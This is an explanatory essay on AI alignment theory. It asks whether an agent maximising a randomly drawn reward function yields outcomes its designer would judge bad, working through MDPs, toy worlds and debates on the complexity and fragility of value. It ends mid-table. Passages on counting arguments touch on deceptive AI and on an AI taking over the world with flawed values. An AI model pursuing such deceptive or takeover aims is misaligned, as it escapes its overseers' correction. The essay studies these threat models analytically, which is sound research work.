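# Does maximising a randomly drawn reward function lead to outcomes the designer would call bad?

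## The question and the concepts it needs

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score. The rule that assigns the score is called the reward function, and designers find it hard to write one that captures everything they care about. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have long asked how bad the outcome could be if the reward function were unrelated to the designer's values. A common answer is that if a powerful system maximised a randomly drawn reward function, the outcome would almost surely be worthless or terrible by the designer's values.

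A well-known version comes from *Random utility function*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment theory. (A utility function scores whole outcomes, and here it means the same thing as a reward function.) In that version, the outcome the agent most prefers among those it can attain has, with very high probability, almost no moral worth, about as much as a heap of paperclips. A related entry, *attainable optimum*, defines such an outcome as the most preferred option that the agent can both find with its limited intelligence and obtain with its limited resources, which may fall well short of the theoretical maximum. Arbital treats the claim as one statement of the complexity of value, the idea that an AI's goals would need "a large amount of data" before it did acceptably right things unaided, as Yudkowsky puts it in *Complexity of value*.

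People dispute the claim mainly because it is used to draw conclusions about real AI systems. The usual inference, as given in the wiki entry *counting arguments in ai safety*, is that only a tiny fraction of the goals a superintelligent AI might end up with would let humanity survive, so without a good reason to expect one of those goals, one should expect one of the others. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reject a closely related inference, that training will probably produce a deceptive AI because there are many goals a deceptive AI could have.

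Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar objection to theorems that shuffle a reward function's scores among the states and count how many of the shuffled versions favour avoiding shutdown. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he was lucky not to be one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options multiplies the shuffled versions that favour crime, but leaves his chance of becoming a criminal roughly unchanged.

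None of this affects the conditional claim. Someone can accept that maximising a random reward function would lead to disaster and still deny that any training process draws one. The conditional can also be false, because a random draw does not by itself make the outcome bad. Any badness must come from the outcomes the agent can reach, the designer's view of them, or the standard used to judge them. One such standard comes from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), which defines when a result counts as catastrophic. Describing outcomes, values and standards precisely requires some terms from the theory of sequential decisions.

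### Environments, policies and rewards

A Markov decision process, or MDP, models an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Textbook definitions usually include the reward function in the MDP. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) leaves it out and uses the term "rewardless MDP", which is more convenient when the environment stays fixed and the reward function varies.

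With finitely many states, a reward function can be written as a reward vector, a list with one number per state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards, which are usually discounted before they are added up. Discounting multiplies each reward by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step before it arrives. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. As γ rises from near 0 to near 1, the agent goes from choosing mainly for the next reward to choosing mainly for rewards in the distant future. The return of a policy is its expected discounted total, and an optimal policy has the highest return possible in the environment.

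A robot in a house can be in one of three states: hall, garden or cellar. It starts in the hall, where at each step it can stay, enter the garden or go down to the cellar. Once it enters the garden or cellar, it must stay there. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the steps have weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10. If the robot goes straight to the garden, it spends the first step in the hall, with weight 1, and all later steps in the garden, with a combined weight of 9. This policy's *occupancy measure*, the discounted time it spends in the hall, garden and cellar respectively, is the vector (1, 9, 0).

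Suppose the robot's reward vector is (0.5, 1, 0), in the order hall, garden, cellar. Multiply each entry of the occupancy measure by the matching entry of the reward vector, add up the products, and the result is 1 × 0.5 + 9 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 9.5, which is the return. Mathematicians call this operation an inner product. The designer may hold different values, say (0.5, 0, 1), and the same occupancy measure then gives the designer's verdict on the robot's behaviour:

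| Policy | Occupancy measure | Return to the robot | Return to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | (10, 0, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Go to the garden | (1, 9, 0) | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to the cellar | (1, 0, 9) | 0.5 | 9.5 |

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, write the general rule as J = η · R, where η (eta) is the occupancy measure and R is the reward vector. They count time spent in each state-action pair, while Turner and colleagues count time in states only, as here, and call this a "visit distribution". The formula separates the environment, which determines the occupancy measures the agent can achieve, from the goals, which are represented by R.

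The formula also explains why maximisers go to extremes. Karwowski and colleagues point out that the achievable occupancy measures form a solid with flat sides, whose corners belong to policies that never randomise. In the house, this solid is a triangle with the three rows of the table as its corners. A robot that delays in the hall before it leaves has an occupancy measure inside the triangle or on an edge. Return is a linear function of the occupancy measure, and a linear function on a triangle is always greatest at some corner. However slightly the robot prefers the garden, it therefore leaves the hall at once and for ever. With rewards of (0.5, 0.51, 0), it does so for a return of 5.09 instead of 5. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all of them by the same positive number, doesn't change its behaviour.

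### Four ways to draw a reward at random

There are infinitely many reward vectors, and no single way of weighting them is the natural one. The literature uses several.

The simplest way to draw a reward function at random is to give each state its own score, independently of the others and from one common distribution. Turner and colleagues often use scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and they average over such draws to compute POWER, their measure of how much a state lets an agent achieve. Independence is a strong assumption. Under it, a high score for a world with eight billion happy people gives no information about the score of a world with one more such person. Human goals are very different, because someone who likes the first world will almost certainly like the second.

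One can also treat the reward vector as an arrow in a space with one dimension per state, with every direction equally likely. To do this, one draws each entry from a bell curve centred on zero and rescales the vector to length one, which does not change behaviour. A vector and its exact negative are then equally likely, so the agent is as likely to get the reverse of the designer's values as the values themselves. Both are very unlikely when there are many states. Karwowski and colleagues note that two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to orthogonal, or nearly at a right angle to each other. Near-orthogonal reward vectors are close to uncorrelated across states.

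Both methods belong to a wider family of distributions that don't change when the outcomes are permuted. These distributions assume only that an outcome's label carries no information about its score, so any score is as likely to land on one outcome as on another. The scores need not be independent. For example, giving a 1 to a single state chosen uniformly at random and a 0 to all the rest also qualifies. Turner and colleagues use a variant that starts from any distribution, even one that puts all its weight on a single known reward function, and considers its "orbit", the set of all distributions obtained by permuting the outcomes. In their sense, a claim holds for "most" reward functions if every orbit has at least as many members for which the claim is true as members for which the opposite is true. This definition counts the members of an orbit without weighting them by likelihood, and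 Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be likelier than others in practice, because designers try to specify good reward functions.

Arbital draws utility functions from a different distribution. Each utility function is a computer program that takes a description of an outcome and returns a number. A program U gets the weight 2^(−K(U)), where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest equivalent program, so ten extra bits cut the weight by a factor of 1,024. This assumes that goals come as compact formal specifications and that shorter ones are more likely. Permuting the outcomes does change this distribution, because outcomes that a short program can single out get far more weight than outcomes that need a long description. Arbital lists possible repairs, including a way to keep almost all of the probability from falling on extremely simple programs and a requirement that an agent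 could physically pursue the goal.

Marklund and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution. They call a reward function *uninformed* when it contains no information about the environment or the designer's values. Formally, its mutual information with the two is zero. Their example is a reward model, a neural network meant to learn what people want, that has random initial settings and has received no human feedback. All the draws above are uninformed as long as they are set up without using information about the environment or the designer's values. A single fixed reward function is also uninformed if someone wrote it down in ignorance of both, so an uninformed reward function need not be random.

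### Bad compared with what

"Worthless or terrible" can mean at least three things, and arguments about random rewards often slide between them.

If an outcome is worse than the status quo, the designer would have done better to leave the agent switched off. Marklund and colleagues use this baseline to define catastrophe. Their "contemporary value" is the best expected result of a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the designer's values. An example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, useless and harmless, while the world carries on as before. The "primordial value" is the best expected result of *maximising* an uninformed reward function with full knowledge of the environment. A performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, which lies between the contemporary value and a point half a standard deviation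 above the primordial value.

An outcome can also be called bad because it falls far below the best the agent could have brought about. This standard is much easier to fail. Curing half of all cancers would be a great improvement on the status quo, but it would still fall far short if the agent could have cured them all.

The outcome may also be close to the worst attainable. An agent reaches the worst outcome by maximising the designer's reward vector with its sign reversed. The robot in the house does this. Each entry of its vector is 1 minus the designer's entry, and it picks the policy the designer likes least of the three. Marklund and colleagues treat this case separately from their own. They expect the result of maximising the reversed vector to be typically far worse than the primordial value, which they place near zero on a scale from −1 to 1.

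Karwowski and colleagues rescale returns so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1, which makes the last two baselines the ends of the scale. The status quo can fall anywhere from 0 to 1. In the house example, if the designer's status quo is a robot that stays in the hall, its value is exactly 0.5.

### A world with 100 end states

A small model shows how the draw and the baselines interact. The agent can reach any of 100 end states with certainty and then remain there. The future is long enough that the route hardly affects the total reward, so the agent picks the end state that scores highest under the drawn reward function. The designer values one of these states, the status quo, at 0.6, five others at 1, and the remaining 94 at 0.

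If the agent's reward function gives each of the 100 end states an independent score drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each has a 1/100 chance of scoring highest. The designer's expected value is therefore the average of the designer's values for the end states, (0.6 + 5 × 1 + 94 × 0) / 100 = 0.056. Leaving the agent switched off would be worth 0.6, more than ten times as much.

Suppose the designer instead values 70 end states at 1 and 29 at 0, with the status quo still at 0.6. The expected value is then (0.6 + 70) / 100 = 0.706, so the designer gains, on average, by switching the agent on. Only the designer's values have changed from the previous example, not the agent, the environment or the draw. With the status quo at 0.6, the designer gains on average only if at least 60 of the other end states are worth 1, since 59 give an expected value of 0.596 and 60 give 0.606.

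The calculation does not require full independence. Any distribution over reward functions that stays the same when the outcomes are permuted gives the same 1/100, provided the agent breaks ties uniformly at random. Drawing reward functions from short programs gives a different result, because it favours end states that are easy to describe. The designer's expected value then depends on whether those end states are good.

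A third version of the world shows how the baselines differ. It has the first set of values, except that one of the 94 worthless end states is now a horror, worth −1.

| End states worth 1, 0 and −1 | Expected value | Chance of ending below the status quo | Position from worst (0) to best (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 94 and 0 | 0.056 | 94% | 0.056 |
| 70, 29 and 0 | 0.706 | 29% | 0.706 |
| 5, 93 and 1 | 0.046 | 94% | 0.523 |

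The horrific outcome barely changes the expected value of the random draw, because the agent has only a one in a hundred chance of picking it. But it extends the range of possible values downwards, so the expected value now lies around the middle of that range instead of near the bottom. A designer in this third world could truthfully say that the result is a disaster compared with the status quo but nowhere near the worst that could happen.

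In the second row, the average is 0.706, but there is a 29% chance of ending with nothing, and a designer who gets only one try might refuse that gamble. The usual claim is about probabilities ("almost surely"), while the comparison of 0.056 with 0.6 is about averages, and the two can lead to different conclusions.

The definition of catastrophe that Marklund and colleagues use can be applied in the first world but not in the second. Take 0.6 as the contemporary value and the average result of the random draw as a stand-in for their primordial value (strictly, they use the best uninformed reward, not a typical one). In the first world, a threshold can lie anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.6. In the second, the random draw already beats the status quo, so no threshold is possible. Their definition assumes that the contemporary value is higher than the primordial one, which need not be true of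 every world.

Finally, the expected value depends on how the modeller divides outcomes into end states, and the figure of 100 was a choice. Suppose the modeller instead splits the status quo into 101 versions that differ only in the position of a grain of sand, all worth 0.6 to the designer, which brings the total to 200 end states. With independent scores, the agent ends up in some version of the status quo with probability 101/200, and the expected value rises from 0.056 to 0.328 although nothing in the world has changed. Splitting the worthless end states instead would lower it. Every draw that treats outcomes as interchangeable has this weakness. A draw over programs is less affected, because a short program can give all 101 versions the same score.

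## The argument from the complexity of human values

In the world with 100 end states, the result depended on how many of them the designer valued, and that number was an assumption of the model. The oldest argument for expecting a disaster is that the number is tiny in the real world. Human values take a long description, the argument goes, so hardly any outcome a random maximiser might choose would satisfy them.

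Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the core of the argument in *Value is Fragile*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. Each of his examples leaves out one part of human values. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted the feeling of discovery or of love, but did not care about real discoveries or real people, could just give itself the feelings. A mind that wanted real discoveries but did not value conscious experience might make them with nobody there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky says he does not know whether such a mind is possible.

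Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose omission would be fatal, not that every omission would be. An online restatement, *Value is complex and fragile*, reuses the boredom example and warns that leaving out even a seemingly trivial value can be disastrous. Yudkowsky rejects the objection that an intelligent agent would eventually get bored. He argues that most possible maximisers would explore only while exploring was worthwhile, then repeat the best option they had found. Human boredom evolved, and other minds need not share it.

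Yudkowsky's evidence that human values are complex is mostly the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, among them health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Yudkowsky argues that these do not reduce to one another. An agent that cared only about happiness might well promote freedom while it had little power, because freedom often makes people happier. With enough power, it would find a more efficient way to produce happiness, such as creating a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness, and would stop promoting freedom. He contrasts morality with finding out what is true, which may have a simple core of preferring simpler hypotheses and updating on the evidence. Such a core could explain how brains that natural selection shaped to find fruit and avoid snakes also discovered general relativity.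 If morality has no such core, an AI that handles familiar moral cases well may still fail on an unfamiliar one.

### What complexity measures

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, in some fixed programming language. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

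Most strings, like the coin flips, can barely be compressed. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−c+1) programs of at most n−c bits, so fewer than one string in 2^(c−1) can be compressed by c bits or more. Yudkowsky uses this fact to argue that nobody will find a short formula for human values. He writes that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes compress to 990 bytes. That is true, but ten bytes are 80 bits, so the actual fraction is far smaller, at less than one in 10^23.

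The statistic supports Yudkowsky's conclusion only if human values resemble a string picked at random. Evolution and culture produced those values, and the rules behind a process can be much shorter than a list of its results. Yudkowsky allows that a tiny program might pick out human values by re-running evolution and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembled humanity. Human values would then be fairly simple in the strict sense. He sets such a program aside because running it would take an unrealistic amount of computing power and mistreat the minds it created. He therefore defends a practical thesis, that no acceptable and reliably knowable method lets people write an AI's goals as a short specification and still get enough of the possible value.

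The random draw on Arbital, by contrast, uses the strict measure, because the program length K(U) in its weights is Kolmogorov complexity. A short program that re-ran evolution would therefore get more weight than a long explicit list of human values, though the proposed requirement that an agent could feasibly pursue the goal would presumably exclude that program. Without amendments, the draw also gives high weight to some of the shortest programs, which return the same number whatever the outcome. An agent with such a utility function has no reason to do anything in particular.

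Arbital also excludes two possible meanings of "random utility function". The first is the utility function of an agent picked at random from all existing agents. The second gives every distinguishable outcome its own independent score between 0 and 1, which Arbital rejects because no agent could feasibly optimise for it. Theorems about independent scores, which Turner and colleagues often use, therefore neither prove nor refute Arbital's thesis that a random maximiser's favourite attainable outcome would almost surely have "near-null goodness".

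### The argument in steps

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human values have no short description.
2. A draw that favours short programs will almost never produce a utility function containing that description.
3. If a utility function leaves human values out, the outcome that scores highest on it has almost nothing that humans value.
4. The agent can bring about that outcome, or something close to it.
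5. The result is therefore almost certainly close to worthless.

The first premise rests more on failed attempts to simplify human values than on proof. Yudkowsky thinks that Bentham failed to reduce all value to pleasure, and that Jürgen Schmidhuber failed to reduce it to the compression of sensory information. He also imagines explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a human in a perfect simulation. Each proposal has to be corrected with a fact that did not follow from the earlier corrections. This makes it plausible that a description of human values would be long, but does not show how long.

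The arithmetic strongly supports the second premise. If an exact specification of human values takes 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, its weight in the draw is 2^(−8,000), about 1 in 10^2,408. But a program could also lead to a good outcome by referring to people and instructing the agent to do what they want. Yudkowsky calls such solutions "meta" and excludes them from his thesis, which concerns goals that somebody writes directly into the AI. A random draw could still produce one, though it would have to include both a way of singling out humans and a definition of wanting. The chance of that is surely small, but it depends on how many bits those two things take to specify, not on the length of a full specification of human values.

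Complexity also matters less to this argument than the name of the thesis suggests, because almost any particular goal is unlikely to be drawn. Even if people wanted only diamonds, and specifying a diamond took 1,000 bits, a random draw would pick that specification with a probability of only 2^(−1,000). The complexity of human values does mean that we cannot expect a preference for short programs to favour them.

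The claim that the agent can reach its optimum assumes that it has one. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) begins its outline of the case for AI risk with the claim that any given superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed. The reasons it lists are that goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable, that training may produce it unintentionally, and that partly goal-directed systems may become more so over time. The thesis about random utility functions assumes goal-directedness, since it concerns an agent that already maximises something.

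The argument also needs to show that an outcome is worthless if human values are missing. The complexity of those values does not support this step, because an outcome can be good even if nobody aimed at it. The most direct defence of the step is in *Review of 'But exactly how complex and fragile?'*, a commentary on an earlier post by Grace. It argues that a world that is decent by human standards takes resources, and that most other purposes are best served by using those resources for something else. This is a claim about competition for matter and energy, so the complexity of human values is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to be true.

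### Complexity, rarity and fragility

Three claims often appear together in this debate. Complexity means that the designer's values need a long description. Rarity means that few possible outcomes are good. Fragility means that a small error in the values an agent optimises for ruins the outcome. Small artificial worlds show that none of these claims implies another.

In the first world there are 8,000 end states, and a separate coin flip determines whether the designer values each one at 1 or 0. Writing down these values takes about 8,000 bits, or 1,000 bytes, and almost certainly no much shorter program could produce them. Yet about half the end states are good, so an agent choosing blindly would succeed about half the time. A small error also does little harm. If 4,000 end states are good and the agent's copy of the list wrongly marks one more as good, the agent has a 1 in 4,001 chance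 of ending up there.

Now suppose an outcome is a setting of 8,000 switches. Coin flips determined the right position of each switch, and an outcome's value is the number of right switches minus the number of wrong ones, divided by 8,000. Nearly every setting is worth close to 0, and one chosen at random almost never scores above 0.05. Good outcomes are therefore extremely rare, and describing the right positions still takes 1,000 bytes. But an agent that knows 950 of those bytes can set 7,600 switches correctly. If it leaves the other 400 to chance, the outcome is worth 0.95 on average, and even if all 400 are wrong, it is worth 0.90.

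Yudkowsky uses almost the same numbers to reach the opposite conclusion. In his illustration, an AI that has 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness may create 0% of the value instead of 95%, for instance because the missing part required somebody to be conscious. The switchboard behaves the same way if its rule is changed so that the outcome is worth 1 when every switch is right and 0 otherwise. The chance that 400 random switches are all right is about 1 in 10^120. This change hardly affects the length of the description, only how the parts combine.

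Simple values can be fragile too. If the designer only wants every switch to be off, one short sentence states the goal, but only one setting in 2^8,000 satisfies it, and an agent that ignores 400 of the switches will almost certainly fail. Similarly, if 99 of 100 end states are worth 1 to the designer and the other is worth 0, an agent whose utility function agrees with the designer's on the 99 but assigns 2 to the other will choose that state.

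| World | Long description? | Good outcomes rare? | Small error ruins the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip list of end states | Yes | No | No |
| Switches, values added up | Yes | Yes | No |
| Switches, all or nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every switch off | No | Yes | Yes |
| One trap among 100 end states | No | No | Yes |

For a random draw, the relevant claim is that good outcomes are rare. The fragility claim concerns near misses, and a utility function picked without regard to human values is hardly ever one. But good outcomes have to be unlikely under the particular method of drawing. "Every switch off" is one good setting among 2^8,000, but a draw that favours short programs would find it fairly often because it is among the easiest settings to describe. The thesis on Arbital therefore needs good outcomes to be hard to describe as well as few. Complex values don't guarantee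 that, since a person with very complicated tastes could still be delighted by something simple.

### Grace's doubts about fragility

In *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, Grace accepts that an imperfect description of human values would miss something, but doubts that it would lose everything. In the standard illustrations, a person writes a definition of human values by hand and forgets boredom or consciousness. She compares this to forgetting nostrils when describing a face. Modern machine-learning systems also represent faces imperfectly, but they seldom make that kind of mistake, and she guesses that learned values would be much closer to human ones than values written by hand would be.

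Grace also questions the illustrations' assumption that an AI takes over the world suddenly and keeps its flawed values for ever. If AI systems instead become a large part of a world in which people go on modifying and replacing them, the outcome depends on how fast people can correct the systems compared with how fast the systems gain influence. Corporations, political competition and some individuals already push the world away from broad human values, while law and social pressure push back. Grace thinks it isn't obvious that imperfectly aligned AI would be worse than these forces, and that the resulting future might still be a wonderful utopia, even if not the best one imaginable.

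The comments on her post bring out a weakness in the comparison with faces. A system that produces typical faces does not search for the most face-like image possible, as an optimiser would. One commenter proposed testing what image most strongly triggers a classifier, then found that when researchers optimise an image to activate parts of a neural network, they tend to get noise and nonsensical fine patterns. A network can recognise ordinary photographs very well and still give its top score to an image no human would accept.

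The later review attributes much of the disagreement to this difference between learning a concept and maximising it. It treats fragility as a measure of sensitivity: how much the value of the outcome changes when the goals change in a certain way and everything else stays fixed. The same slightly wrong utility function can go into a superintelligent maximiser or into a quantilizer, a milder optimiser that picks at random among fairly high-scoring options instead of taking the highest. In the world with one trap, the maximiser gets 0, while an agent with the same error in its values that picked at random among its ten highest-scoring end states would get 0.9 on average. People who imagine different kinds of agent can therefore disagree about whether value is fragile even when they agree about human values.

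John Wentworth, in the same discussion, replies that it is more useful to consider how one measures a "small" error. Two goals that seem close to a human may be far apart in a neural network's representation of the world, and vice versa. The review cites a reassuring theorem for one way of measuring error. If the agent's reward differs from the designer's by at most ε (epsilon) in every state, the designer loses at most 2ε per time step when the agent perfectly maximises the wrong reward. The agent may overrate its own plan by up to ε per step and underrate the designer's best plan by up to ε per step. If the designer's plan were better by more than 2ε per step, the agent would have preferred it too. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weights on the time steps add up to 10, so an error of at most 0.01 in any state reduces the designer's total reward by at most 0.2, out of a possible 10 when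 rewards lie between 0 and 1.

This guarantee doesn't cover the trap, because the trap's single wrong entry is off by 2. It doesn't cover Yudkowsky's examples either, since a mind without boredom gives an endlessly repeated experience nearly the highest possible score, while a human would give it nearly the lowest. Fragility matters only if the agent's values are badly wrong about some outcomes and the agent can find and reach those outcomes. Wentworth sketches the same idea with calculus. Around the best outcome, value falls off steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others, so an error does serious damage only if the agent is free to move in a steep direction.

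The discussion did not settle whether learned values would contain such errors, which is an empirical question. Rohin Shah expected that networks with richer data would come to share most human concepts. Wentworth accepted this for concepts such as "tree" but not for values, and added that nobody would be able to check whether the networks' concepts matched human ones. They eventually found that they were partly answering different questions. Shah was predicting what would happen, while Wentworth considered a system unsafe unless somebody could verify that it was safe.

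### From slightly wrong to as good as random

In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for an argument that fragility is general, not limited to a few well-chosen examples. The closest he finds is "extremal Goodhart", a variant of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. A slightly wrong utility function and the true one may rank familiar outcomes similarly, but a powerful optimiser searches a far larger space, where the rankings may differ. If the rankings are completely unrelated there, a top score on the wrong function carries no information about true value, and the expected true value of the chosen outcome is just the average across the space.

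This step connects fragility with the random draw, because it would make a near miss as bad as a reward function picked at random. How bad that is would again depend on the average outcome. Yudkowsky thinks a random arrangement of matter and energy is worth next to nothing. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, and says its defenders need to explain much better when and why the correlation fails. The correlation holds in the switchboard with added values, where an agent that is wrong about 5% of the switches still does very well at the extreme.

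Carlsmith also points out that the argument applies to people as well as machines, because it sets no minimum difference between two sets of values. Some of his friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss or with good experiences inside a simulation, which are among Yudkowsky's examples of a future that has lost all its value. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness minus suffering, and negative utilitarians, who want above all to remove suffering, agree about most everyday choices. At the extreme, however, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians with slightly different definitions of pleasure would look like paperclip maximisers to each other. Without some limit, the argument implies that each person should trust only their own present self with the future.

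Carlsmith rejects that conclusion. He thinks a great many people, given such power, would do far better than paperclips. This is compatible with strong fragility if humans would converge on the same values after enough reflection, but he calls that a substantive and convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. Otherwise, fragility is weaker than the slogans suggest, at least for differences of the size found among humans. That would weaken the case that near misses are just as bad as a random utility function, but it would not help with the random function itself, which has no human starting point.

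In later work he adds that extreme optimisation is a separate assumption, which the standard example of a paperclip maximiser makes easy to overlook. Paperclips are so far from human values that even mild pursuit of them leaves little that people want. An AI with slightly distorted ideas of helpfulness and honesty might have to optimise much harder before its behaviour diverged from that of a genuinely helpful one.

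### How much of the best future a typical one achieves

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, is the fullest recent treatment of rarity, though it is about futures rather than AI goals. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider all the futures humanity might reach if it survives, weighted by how likely each is if people try no harder than today to bring about the best outcome. They ask what share of these futures would achieve most of the possible value. On their scale, extinction scores 0 and a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go scores 1. A "mostly-great" future scores above 0.5, so it is better than a 50-50 gamble between extinction and a future that scores 1. They call a moral view "fussy" if mostly-great futures are very unlikely by its standards, say below 1%, and "easygoing" to the extent that they are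 likely.

One test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, with little suffering and no war. Even this society could have a serious moral flaw that none of its inhabitants noticed. It might mistreat digital minds, or be far too small by the standards of someone who wants as many good lives as possible. Similarly, a civilisation that filled the universe with blissful but passive beings would achieve a great deal if only experience matters, but would miss nearly all the value it could have created if knowledge and friendship matter too.

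Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate how a single flaw can do so much damage with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With N factors, the expected value is 2^(−N). For five factors, this is about 0.03. A five-factor future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. A future with factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 has a high average, 0.78, but their product is 0.021. If value were the average of the factors, the expected value would be 0.5 for any N. The result therefore depends on whether real goods multiply or add, which is also the difference between the two switchboards. They offer human wellbeing as a partial analogy, since severe depression or chronic pain can spoil a life that is otherwise going well.

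They then sort moral views by their mathematical form. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, a flourishing civilisation that spans the Milky Way achieves about one 20-billionth of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. To come close to the best possible outcome, a civilisation must also use those resources in nearly the best way, and they expect the best uses to be far better than most others. Other views put an upper limit on value. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity's contribution is such a small part of the total that value again grows almost in proportion to it.

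A low limit on humanity's own contribution changes the result, but only if one subtracts bad things from good things before applying the limit. Suppose one instead limits good and bad things separately, and a common-sense utopia around a single star gets more than halfway to the upper limit. A single star system full of equally intense suffering then gets more than halfway to the lower limit. In a civilisation spread over 10^22 stars, one such system is enough to keep the total below 0.5.

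| How the view scores futures | An unsteered future, from extinction (0) to the best feasible (1) |
|---|---|
| In proportion to well-used resources | Nearly worthless |
| With a limit on the value of the whole universe | Nearly worthless, for the same reason |
| With a low limit on humanity's contribution, good and bad scored separately | Below 0.5 after a trace of badness; around 0 or lower after a lot |
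| With a low limit on humanity's contribution, bad subtracted from good first | Possibly above 0.5 despite a good deal of badness |
| As a product of five random factors | About 0.03 on average |
| As an average of five random factors | Mediocre: 0.5 on average |

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are probably wrong. The only easygoing form they find, which subtracts bad from good first, has strange consequences. It implies that a future in which millions of galaxies of suffering exactly balance millions of galaxies of happiness would be worth nothing, and that adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make it mostly great. Their survey covers only views that can compare every pair of gambles, so it leaves out views on which some futures are incomparable.

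Someone unsure which view is right cannot just average them, either. In one of their examples, a common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on an unlimited view and 0.8 on each of two limited ones. With equal confidence in each view, the average is 0.533. This seemingly easygoing result depends on an arbitrary choice to put extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 on all three views. They argue that the more defensible ways of comparing views give the unlimited one more weight.

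All these scores compare a future with the best feasible one, so a common-sense utopia can score close to 0 and still be an enormous improvement on the present. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one of the essay series' authors acknowledges that a score of 0.00001 sounds barren, but that today's world without any of its pain and harm might score no higher. Arbital's claim is much stronger, because it equates the result of a random utility function with a universe of paperclips. Such a universe scores 0 even if one averages the factors, since it contains nobody to be happy or free. The easygoing views therefore help only if a random maximiser leaves people alive, which depends on which outcomes it can reach and what it needs to reach them.

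## What near-orthogonality does and does not imply

Another argument for expecting disaster relies on geometry instead of description length. In a world with many states, a random reward vector is almost always nearly orthogonal to the designer's. This is easy to prove, but it does not imply that an agent maximising the random reward will do badly by the designer's values. The simplest case, a single choice among N outcomes, shows why.

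### The angle between two reward vectors

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose the designer's and agent's vectors both have length one, and the agent's direction is uniformly random in n dimensions. Rotating the space changes neither the angle between them nor the distribution of the draw, so we can assume the designer's vector lies along the first axis. The cosine of the angle is then the first coordinate of the agent's vector. That coordinate's distribution is symmetric about 0, so its mean is 0. The squares of all n coordinates add up to 1 and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/n. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√n. With 3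 dimensions this is 0.58, and large cosines are common. With 10,000 dimensions it is 0.01, and the cosine falls outside the range from −0.04 to 0.04 in only about one in 16,000 draws.

Near-orthogonality holds for directions spread evenly around zero. If the entries of both vectors are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the cosine is close to 0.75, an angle of about 41°. The average product of two matching entries is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, the average square of an entry is 1/3, and the ratio of the two is 3/4. The cosine is high even though the vectors are independent, because all their entries are positive and so they share a constant part. Adding 10 to every entry raises the cosine to 0.999 without changing how an agent maximising either reward would behave.

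Subtracting each vector's mean from its entries corrects this, and the cosine of the centred vectors is the ordinary correlation coefficient. In the earlier house example, the robot's vector is (0.5, 1, 0) and the designer's is (0.5, 0, 1). Their raw cosine is 0.2, which looks like mild agreement. The centred vectors are (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), and their cosine is −1, consistent with the robot choosing the policy the designer liked least.

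### One choice among N outcomes

The calculation for the world with 100 end states works for any number of outcomes. If the draw treats all outcomes alike and is independent of the designer's values, the designer's expected value is the average value of the outcomes. Giving the agent more outcomes to choose from does not lower this value, as long as the new outcomes are as good on average as the old ones.

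The gap between this result and the designer's own best choice grows with N. Suppose the designer's values for the outcomes are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Number of outcomes | Agent maximises the designer's values | Agent maximises a random reward | Agent maximises the designer's values with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
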